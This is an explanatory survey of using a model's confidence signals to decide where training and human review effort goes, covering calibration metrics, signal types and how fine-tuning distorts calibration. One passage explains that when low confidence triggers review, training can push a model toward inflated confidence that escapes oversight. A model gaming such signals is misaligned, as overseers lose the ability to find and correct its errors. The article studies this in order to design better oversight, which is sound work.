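# Using a Model's Own Uncertainty to Decide How Hard to Train or Oversee It

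## What it means to let uncertainty set the effort

Uncertainty-guided training and oversight is a family of methods for rationing effort in the development of AI models. Labels, expert reviewers and testing time are expensive, so developers use more of them on outputs with a low *confidence signal*, a number taken from the model that should show how likely its output is to be right. Low confidence means the same thing as high uncertainty. An *effort rule* is a function that turns the signal into an amount of training or oversight.

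In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a language model helped to settle the reference answers for items of information from clinical trial protocols, and gave a confidence score with each decision. Under a simple effort rule, two experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest scores, and they agreed with the model on 35. They also did a *random audit*, a check of outputs picked by chance whatever their confidence, on 24 of the remaining items and agreed with the model on all 24. The audit is the only evidence about the items that the rule did not select for review, and it is weak evidence, because if one in ten of those items were wrong, a random sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time.

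Instead of reviewing a low-scoring case, the developers could train harder on it by giving it more weight or loosening the regularization (the penalties that discourage large changes to a model's parameters). They could also augment it by adding reworded or altered copies to the training data, or give it to a red team, testers who try to make the model fail.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two cutoffs on an uncertainty score to choose among three levels of labeling effort. A fast model labels cases below the lower cutoff, a slower reasoning model labels those between the two, and a person labels those above the upper one. The method sets the cutoffs using a sample with some known labels, choosing the least expensive pair that keeps a statistical upper bound on the error rate within a chosen tolerance. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this cut the cost of labeling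 by 78.51% compared with using experts throughout, while keeping the error rate below 5%. The guarantee assumes that later cases resemble the sample.

A rule can be continuous too. Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, train language agents partly by having them predict useful pieces of what a search engine or web page will return. Each piece gets the training weight

$$w = (1-q)^{\gamma},$$

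where $q$ is the model's average (geometric mean) probability for the tokens of the true text and $\gamma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. With $\gamma = 2$, a piece at $q = 0.5$ has weight 0.25 and a piece at $q = 0.9$ has weight 0.01, so the model all but stops training on what it already predicts well.

### Where the idea comes from

The oversight half of the scheme comes from the *reject option* in classification, which lets a classifier abstain and pass the case to someone else. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimal rule for when to reject. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$. If the likeliest class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the classifier should reject whenever $1-p$ exceeds $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works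 through the case $c = 0.2$, where the classifier answers only if $p$ is above 0.8 and treats 0.88 and 0.96 the same. Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when they contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between mistakes and rejections, and most of the difficulty with language models is a version of that problem.

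The idea of using uncertainty to guide training comes from active learning, where the learning algorithm picks which examples a person should label. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called their method *uncertainty sampling*. They had 319,463 news headlines and wanted classifiers for rare topics, some of which covered fewer than one headline in a thousand, so a random sample would contain almost no positive examples. They trained a first classifier on three positive headlines, used it to score all the others, took the four with estimated probabilities nearest 50% (two above, two below), looked up their labels, retrained, and repeated this 249 times. Classifiers trained on fewer than 1,000 labels chosen this way usually matched those trained on 100,000 or more random ones, and in some cases the method reduced the number of labels needed 500-fold.

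That figure slightly overstates the method's advantage. On six of the ten topics, the classifier did better with the small sample than with the entire training set, which Lewis and Gale took as a sign that it made poor use of large samples. They also gave two warnings that still apply: a single classifier underestimates its own uncertainty, and an unrepresentative starting sample can delay the search for a long time.

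### Uncertainty that training can remove

A model's confidence score can be low because the model lacks knowledge or because the outcome is random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but could remove the uncertainty about the word by checking a dictionary. Uncertainty that more information can remove is called *epistemic*, and the kind that remains, as with the coin toss, is called *aleatoric*.

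Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to train more. Extra training on the result of a coin toss can only teach a model which side landed up, and a model that memorizes this becomes more confident but no better at predicting the next toss. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (2019) therefore proposed selecting training examples by the epistemic part alone. Experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) support this: active learning improved most with a measure of how much the plausible models disagree about the most likely label, which is zero when they all pick the same one. Human review is different, because a reviewer is useful wherever the output may be wrong, including when the request is ambiguous.

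A single uncertainty score does not show what kind of uncertainty produced it. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 confidence signals on five models with 539 questions, each in three versions, one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. If a question asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model that knows both will split its probability between them. With $N$ equally good answers, each gets $1/N$, so a signal based on token probabilities can make the model look ignorant when it knows all of them. The vague questions had the opposite effect, because the models chose one interpretation and answered confidently. Confidence figures that the models wrote themselves scored an average of 0.611 on the single-answer questions but 0.262 on those with several answers, on a scale where 0 is random ranking and 1 is perfect.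 An effort rule based on such a signal would direct training to questions the model can already answer and miss the vague ones, where it should have asked for clarification.

Estimating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately has not solved this. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites experiments across many methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they measured nearly the same thing.

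More data does not always close a knowledge gap. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the test question comes from another, where a hidden fact fixes the answer. One example from the second region removes the uncertainty completely, but no amount of data from the first reduces it. The case is artificial, but it seems right that increasing the training weight on existing data helps only if that data bears on the gap. Otherwise, the effort should go into finding different data.

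### Whose uncertainty

A confidence signal measures different things depending on which model produces it. The model that wrote an answer can signal its confidence in that answer. The signal can also come from a *reward model*, which learns to predict which outputs people prefer and then scores another model's outputs during training. Its uncertainty is about whether the score is right, and a good answer can still get an uncertain score. A *surrogate model* is a separate statistical model, fitted to past test results, that predicts where the tested model will fail and estimates how certain each prediction is. Its uncertainty mostly reflects where nobody has tested yet.

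These signals can easily conflict on a single case. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about children's drug doses with high confidence, but the reward model has seen few comparisons of pediatric answers and the surrogate has no test results for similar questions. The chatbot's own signal would give no reason for extra effort. The reward model's uncertainty would justify collecting more human preferences on such answers, and the surrogate's would justify having testers try such questions.

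*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a related tradeoff in older systems. A filter that is separate from the classifier and uses only the input can detect cases unlike the training data, but it usually can't detect where the classifier performs poorly. A filter that uses the classifier's output can do this, but it is only as good as the confidence measure it relies on.

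### Calibration and ranking quality

A confidence signal can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of right answers, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. *Ranking quality* is how well the signal gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the absolute values.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It assigns 90% confidence to five of them, of which four are right, and 60% to the other five, of which two are right.

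The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If half the answers have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.4, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2, AUROC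 is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and lower is better:

$$\frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 3(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.225.$$

The one wrong answer at 90% accounts for over a third of the total. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, which here is the lowest. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 90% gives 0.25. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution (how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy) and the uncertainty in the outcomes. Resolution is subtracted, so the score in this example is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24.

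The table keeps the same ten answers and changes only the reported confidence. The last two columns show the results of a rule that sends every answer with confidence below 70% to a reviewer.

| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Answers reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 | 5 | 3 of 4 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 | 5 | 3 of 4 |
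| 99% and 75% | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.279 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 10 | 4 of 4 |

A uniform 60% confidence has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding where to look. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also point out this weakness of ECE in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, though they consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment. Which measure is more useful for setting effort depends on the rule. A fixed cutoff needs calibration, since with the inflated scores in the third row nothing would be reviewed. A fixed budget, such as "review the least confident half", needs only the ranking and would catch the same three errors in each of the first three rows.

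The two properties also change separately in real models. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained a small model for five rounds on its own answers. AUROC barely changed, from 0.711 to 0.704, but the model, which was calibrated at first thanks to a correction fitted at the start, became about 5 percentage points overconfident. Accuracy also fell from 0.867 to 0.800 on the fifth of test questions where the model was most confident. AUROC barely reflects this drop because it averages over all pairs of correct and incorrect answers, even though an effort rule would leave exactly these confident answers alone.

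### Three questions for any scheme

Whether such a scheme works depends on whether the uncertainty signal survives training, which errors the rule misses, and whether the model can influence the signal.

Training can make the uncertainty signal less reliable because it changes the model that produces the signal. Three training methods recur in this field. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) has the model produce answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as a unit test. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains directly on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Standard RLVR and DPO reward correct or preferred answers but not accurate confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence by sampling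 many answers to a question and taking the share that agreed in meaning. Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were well calibrated on this measure in ordinary question answering, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke that calibration. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

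The errors a rule misses are *confident errors*, wrong outputs with high confidence. *Pinocchio* (2026) sorts a model's outputs into three tiers, and 27 of the 571 in its "reliable" tier were wrong, or 4.7%. That tier held only 30% of the outputs, and the other 70% still needed checking. Whether a rule catches confident errors depends largely on whether the right answer is already known. Ran and colleagues' scheme uses the probability the model gives to the *true* text. A confidently wrong model gives that text a low probability, so the case gets extra weight. Without a known answer, a rule can use only the model's confidence in its own output, so the same mistake gets the least attention.

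A model's influence over the uncertainty signal matters most when the model reports its own confidence. If low confidence triggers extra review, and training rewards outputs that pass without trouble, then training favors high confidence whether or not it is accurate. A proper scoring rule counters this by giving the best expected score for reporting the true probability. But this works only if the reported confidence affects nothing besides the score, and under an effort rule it also determines how much training or oversight is applied.

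## Choosing an uncertainty signal and testing it

Which confidence signals a developer can use depends on their access to the model. A developer who trains a model can read its token probabilities and internal activations, but one who uses it through a company's interface may see only text. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models, seven of which did not expose token probabilities.

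| Signal | Access needed | Cost (one answer = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Yes/No judgment of the answer | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Agreement among ten samples | Text | 11 |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | 1 |
| Ensemble | Several models | 1 per model |
| Probe on activations | Model internals | 1, plus labeled examples |

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) is the source for the compute requirements of the Yes/No, sampling and verbalized signals. It compared them on models that handle both images and text.

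### Token probabilities and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, given the question $x$, is the product

$$c(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The product of the token probabilities, $c$, shrinks with length regardless of the answer's quality. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and fifty give 0.005. The usual correction is the geometric mean, $c^{1/T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. It is 0.9 in both cases. But a single low-probability token barely lowers the geometric mean. A sentence with 49 tokens at 0.99 and a one-token date at 0.2 still scores 0.96.

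Classification tasks allow a better correction. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the permitted labels $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\hat c(y\mid x)=\frac{c(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}c(y'\mid x)}.$$

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, with the other 0.60 going to openings such as "The". The raw confidence in "Yes" is 0.30, but the normalized confidence, which divides by the total for the two labels, is 0.75. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, normalizing raised the AUROC of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 0.457, worse than chance, to 0.788. It barely changed the AUROC of GLM-4 9B (0.833 to 0.826) and slightly lowered that of Qwen3 30B (0.796 to 0.778), presumably because those models already put nearly all their probability on the labels.

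Entropy uses the whole distribution instead of only the top answer:

$$H=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x).$$

Two predictions with the same top probability can have different entropies. With three labels, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give an entropy of 0.67, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.95. In free text, entropy also rises when a model could phrase one answer in many ways. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, warns that token-level measures therefore mix variety of wording with doubt about the answer.

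### Asking the model to judge its answer

For open questions, Xie and colleagues use *self-evaluation*. The model answers, and a second prompt asks whether the answer is correct and allows only Yes or No. The signal is

$$s=\frac{p_Y}{p_Y+p_N},$$

where $p_Y$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities that the reply begins with "Yes" and with "No". This is a version of an older method called P(True), which reads the probability of "True" in the same way.

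Xie and colleagues tested five open models without extra training. They used label probabilities on four classification tasks and self-evaluation on three sets of math and trivia questions. The table gives averages over the seven tasks, with the lowest and highest task values in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.806 (0.750–0.863) | 0.163 (0.069–0.255) |
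| Qwen3 30B | 85.4% | 0.810 (0.710–0.859) | 0.116 (0.026–0.181) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.1% | 0.749 (0.686–0.819) | 0.256 (0.121–0.411) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 0.786 (0.683–0.831) | 0.159 (0.045–0.231) |
| GLM-4 9B | 77.3% | 0.792 (0.734–0.833) | 0.111 (0.016–0.315) |

The ranking is useful on every task, but the calibration is often poor because most confidences are very close to 0 or 1. When Xie and colleagues sorted Qwen3 4B's BoolQ answers by confidence into ten equal groups, the second-lowest group had an average confidence of 1.000, but only 64.5% of its answers were right. On trivia questions, they used the signal to decide when the model should look up documents. Raising the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.90 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so the cutoff gave almost no control over how often the model looked things up. Supervised fine-tuning restored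 most of that control.

A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be judging. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, along with one of the four options as a proposed answer. They put that answer in either the model's own turn or the user's. Models were more confident in the same answer when it was in their own turn, by an average of 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 when they wrote a percentage, and 26.8 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Only one option can be right, so a model's confidences in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to 198% to 315% in the model's turn and 135% to 243% in the user's.

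The researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, so some of these "own" answers may be ones the models would never have given. But the gap also appeared on math problems with free-form answers, where it averaged 10 to 20 points, and in GPT-5.2 on MMLU, where it was 8 to 22 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This needs no retraining, and it may also help with Xie and colleagues' self-evaluation, since their example prompt leaves the answer in the model's turn. However, the evidence for it concerns calibration, which can change without affecting how answers are ranked. If every confidence score fell by the same amount, for example, the ranking would stay the same. A developer with a fixed review budget should therefore check the AUROC before expecting any benefit.

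### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model gives a different answer each time, at most one of those answers can usually be right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a signal. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They then computed the entropy over groups:

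$$SE=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x).$$

In the simplest version, $P(c\mid x)$ is the share of samples in group $c$. Ten matching answers give a semantic entropy of 0, a split of seven, two and one gives 0.80, and ten different answers give 2.30. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). The open models in that comparison are now old, and P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller today.

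The grouping step can separate answers that should count as the same. Farquhar and colleagues' method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so it flagged a correct response as uncertain. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, ran into the same problem when a model kept naming Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details each time. They fixed it by extracting the short answer before grouping.

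A more serious limit is that semantic entropy is zero when a model makes the same mistake in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such errors. Training can make them more common, since *BODHI* (2026) found that samples from models trained with reinforcement learning varied less in meaning.

Measured entropy also depends on the number of samples. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that average entropy over 161 programming tasks was 1.44 bits with five samples, 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50. Five samples can give at most 2.32 bits, so they might never reach a cutoff chosen with 30.

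Sampling can also cost more than it saves. Pishehvar and colleagues used semantic entropy to decide when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. If the small model answers $k$ times, a share $r$ of questions goes on to the large model, and a large-model answer costs $\gamma$ times a small-model one, the scheme is cheaper than always using the large model only if

$$\gamma>\frac{k}{1-r}.$$

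With ten samples and 56% of questions handed on, $\gamma$ had to exceed about 23 for the scheme to save computation. The large model had about 12 times as many parameters as the small one, so by that rough measure the scheme used 39% more computation than running the large model on every question. Five samples ranked errors just as well (AUROC 0.865, against 0.862 with ten) and reduced the computation, while three lowered the AUROC to 0.791. The computation spent on sampling matters mainly when the extra effort is itself computation, because an hour of an expert's time costs far more than generating ten short answers.

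### Verbalized confidence

The confidence figure a model writes is often the only uncertainty signal available, and it tends to be too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

Verbalized confidence is also coarse. Sun and colleagues found that it ranked cases well in yes/no classification, but across 25 combinations of models and datasets it took a median of only six distinct values, and 58% of cases shared the most common one. A developer who wants to review the least confident 10% of cases may therefore find no cutoff that selects exactly that share. Asking for three decimals made the ranking worse in all six tests. Asking ten sub-questions about each case and combining the scores with a fitted regression raised the median to 228 distinct values, but it took ten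 times the compute and improved the ranking in only 4 of the 25 combinations.

A model's verbalized confidence may not be an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give that answer to a user or withhold it. Verbalized confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models on two multiple-choice tests, its AUROC for correctness was 0.53 to 0.65 when the models picked from a scale of labeled levels, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. If Kumaran is right, training that makes a model more willing to commit to its answers could raise its verbalized confidence without making it more accurate.

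### Ensembles and probes

An ensemble is a set of models that answer the same question. If model $m$ of $M$ gives the distribution $p_m$ and the average is $\bar p$, a standard measure of their disagreement is

$$D=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

Two models that both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 have $D=0$, while a pair at 0.9 and 0.1 has $D=0.37$, though the average is 0.5 in both cases. Disagreement is therefore the signal closest to epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more training can remove. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so developers usually combine existing ones. Soiffer and colleagues, cited by Pishehvar and colleagues, used agreement among several small models to decide when to call a larger one. The combination matched the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model with 40% of the compute. However, models trained on similar text can share mistakes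 and agree on the wrong answer.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts correctness from a model's internal activations. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical one. It runs the question and an answer through the model, takes the activation vector $h^{(l)}$ of the last token at layer $l$, and fits a logistic regression,

$$\hat p=\sigma(w^{\top}h^{(l)}+b),$$

on answers already labeled right or wrong, where $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. It does this for every layer and keeps the one with the best AUROC on separate data.

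Probes take very little compute to run but may fail on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC of 0.687, and it did worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Long reasoning can also make uncertainty harder for a linear probe to detect. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe that read a model's activations before the model answered had an AUROC of 0.64 at a high reasoning setting, while a small neural network reached 0.76.

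No uncertainty signal is best in every setting. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 on one dataset and 0.46 on another, while P(True) ranged from 0.37 to 0.65. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that both usually beat token entropy in models that process audio, but that the ranking was less consistent on tests of trustworthiness. A sensible starting point is normalized token probability for fixed labels and self-evaluation for open answers, with semantic entropy where the extra training or oversight takes enough work to justify drawing ten samples. Verbalized confidence is mostly a fallback for when only the model's text is available.

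### What each effort rule needs

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 500 questions, 100 at each of five confidence levels around 0.7. Further training then changes none of the answers but raises the model's confidence in each one, multiplying the implied odds by 21.

| Right answers out of 100 | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.969 |
| 65 | 0.65 | 0.975 |
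| 70 | 0.70 | 0.980 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.984 |
| 79 | 0.79 | 0.988 |

A rule that reviews every answer with confidence below 0.8 flags all 500 answers before the change and none after it, so it then misses all 151 errors. A rule that reviews the least confident 10% picks 50 answers from the first row both times and catches about 20 errors. The AUROC stays at 0.59 while the ECE rises from 0 to 0.28.

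The fixed cutoff and cutoffs based on the costs of errors and reviews need calibration only near the cutoff. Developers can fix a cutoff by using labeled data to rescale the confidences, here by dividing the odds by 21. But *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that many such corrections keep the cases in the same order, so they can't fix poor ranking.

Rules that set a continuous weight need the confidence to be calibrated over its whole range. If the weight is $(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the confidence, raising $q$ from 0.70 to 0.98 cuts the weight from 0.09 to 0.0004. Rescaling the weights to a fixed total would restore the overall amount of training but not the original proportions between cases.

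Even a fixed budget fails if the software rounds the signal. In Qwen3 4B's BoolQ results, the nine most confident groups all had an average confidence of 1.000, but their accuracy rose from 64.5% to 99.7%. Only the later decimals separated the groups, so developers should store log-probabilities at full precision.

Some rules need a signal that predicts whether the extra effort will help. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) treats this as a separate test from calibration and ranking. In Pishehvar and colleagues' experiment on grade-school math problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. Its AUROC was only 0.734 for predicting which questions the small model would get wrong and the large one right, because both models failed on some of the hardest questions.

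### Why a single ECE figure can mislead

A low ECE can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a chatbot gives 80% confidence to every answer, and half the questions are about billing and half about medicine. If it gets all the billing questions right and 60% of the medical ones, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident about medicine by 20 percentage points. A low average ECE can also hide a high ECE in one area. GLM-4 9B had the lowest average ECE in Xie and colleagues' table, but its ECE on trivia was 0.315.

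ECE also improves when a model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence doesn't change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this for a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If its accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{ECE}=|a-q|.$$

If a model reports 0.95 confidence on every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05 when it is right 90% of the time and 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time, but in neither case does its confidence show which answers are wrong. When Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models at matched accuracy, the one that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the confidence scores, and that papers rarely justify this choice.

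### Testing a signal before use

The test cases should be a random sample of the real workload, excluding any used to train the model, fit a probe or choose a prompt. The test should use the same prompt as the scheme, because results may not carry over between formats. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared 20 models on two tests, one in which they gave a confidence figure and one in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw an answer. The models' AUROCs on the two tests had a rank correlation of zero.

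The software that reads the answers needs checking too. In the first version of Cacioli's data, it recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it found no number. This happened on 980 of 1,500 questions for GPT-oss-120B. The model's AUROC was 0.530 with those values and 0.800 without them.

Tests on only a few questions are unreliable. Pishehvar and colleagues got a promising AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63 on 15 questions, but it fell to chance on 100. They also recommend comparing any signal with a simple measure of how hard the question looks. On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy, which took ten samples per question, had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, but a rule that only counted digits and operations did about as well, with 0.839 and 0.830. On the grade-school math problems, semantic entropy beat the simple measure, scoring 0.871 against 0.649 for the number of steps in the solution.

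The next step is to check the results by subgroup. The stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 across all of Cacioli's questions, but 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485, about chance, on natural science. Subgroup estimates are unstable when there are few errors. Half of the model-and-subject combinations in that study had 20 errors or fewer, and a model's pattern across subjects on one half of the questions poorly predicted its pattern on the other half. It is better to pick a few subgroups where mistakes would be serious and keep labeling until each has at least a few dozen errors.

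The developer should then measure accuracy in the top-confidence group, since the rule won't act on those answers. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% were right, so a rule that reviewed only answers below 90 would have missed 21 errors. Claude Fable 5's accuracy was much closer to its confidence, with 94.8% right at an average confidence of 94.5%. Confirming that a top group is very reliable takes many labels. Even if 300 random answers from it contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level.

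The last measurement is the share of all errors that the rule catches at the planned review budget, which AUROC alone does not give. Qwen3 4B had similar AUROCs on BoolQ (0.817) and on trivia without documents (0.829). By Xie and colleagues' group figures, reviewing the least confident 10% of answers would catch 29% of the errors on BoolQ but only 18% on trivia. The model got 46% of the trivia questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking could catch no more than 22% of the errors by reviewing 10% of the answers. On BoolQ, reviewers would need to check about 20% of the answers to catch half the errors, and half the answers to catch nine in ten.

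## What fine-tuning does to calibration and how to repair it

Fine-tuning can change a model's confidence signal, so test results for the signal apply only to the version of the model that produced it. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave an early public example of this change after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. Multiple-choice questions are the easy case because a single token can hold the whole answer. Work from 2025 and 2026 extends to free-form answers and compares training methods.

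### Why pretrained models are calibrated over meanings

A base model's loss is the *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. This loss doesn't measure meaning, so it is surprising that base models are calibrated over groups of answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

To explain this, Nakkiran and colleagues use a function $B$ that assigns each possible answer $z$ to a question $x$ to a class of answers with the same meaning. The probability of class $k$ is

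$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x),$$

and the model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely class.

Suppose that among questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7, the most likely meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its loss by multiplying the probability of every answer in the top class by 0.64 and rescaling, which takes the class from 0.7 to 0.6. The expected loss falls by

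$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes all the improvements that are easy to learn.

This adjustment can be hard to learn because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, so it must be able to estimate how likely it is to end up at "Paris". It can do this for a simple factual question, but usually not for a math problem it hasn't worked through yet. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can estimate the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. Only the equivalence between calibration and the loss has a full proof. The other steps rest on proofs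 of weaker claims and on experiments.

The researchers ran over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and had the models answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning (*chain-of-thought*). Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. The instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

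Chain-of-thought reasoning worsened calibration on math even in base models, but it made them underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, though often only a modest share of samples agreed on it. If 60% of samples agree on answers that are right 98% of the time, and every answer with less than 80% agreement goes to review, reviewers will see many correct answers.

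Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and one after SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining and DPO does not. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive DPO or reinforcement learning, but it doesn't imply that they must break it. The comparison also covers only one family of models.

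The theory also suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to each base model and trained it to predict the distribution of that model's answers from the question alone. On grade-school math, models whose adapters predicted this distribution well were also better calibrated. A developer could use the test to find types of question where agreement among samples may be an unreliable signal, though the evidence so far covers only base models.

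### Why rewarding only correctness produces certainty

Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and the right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But if training rewards only correct answers, a model that answers A 60% of the time gets an average reward of $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, while one that always answers A gets 0.6. Training therefore favors the second model, whose samples all agree even though 40% of its answers are wrong.

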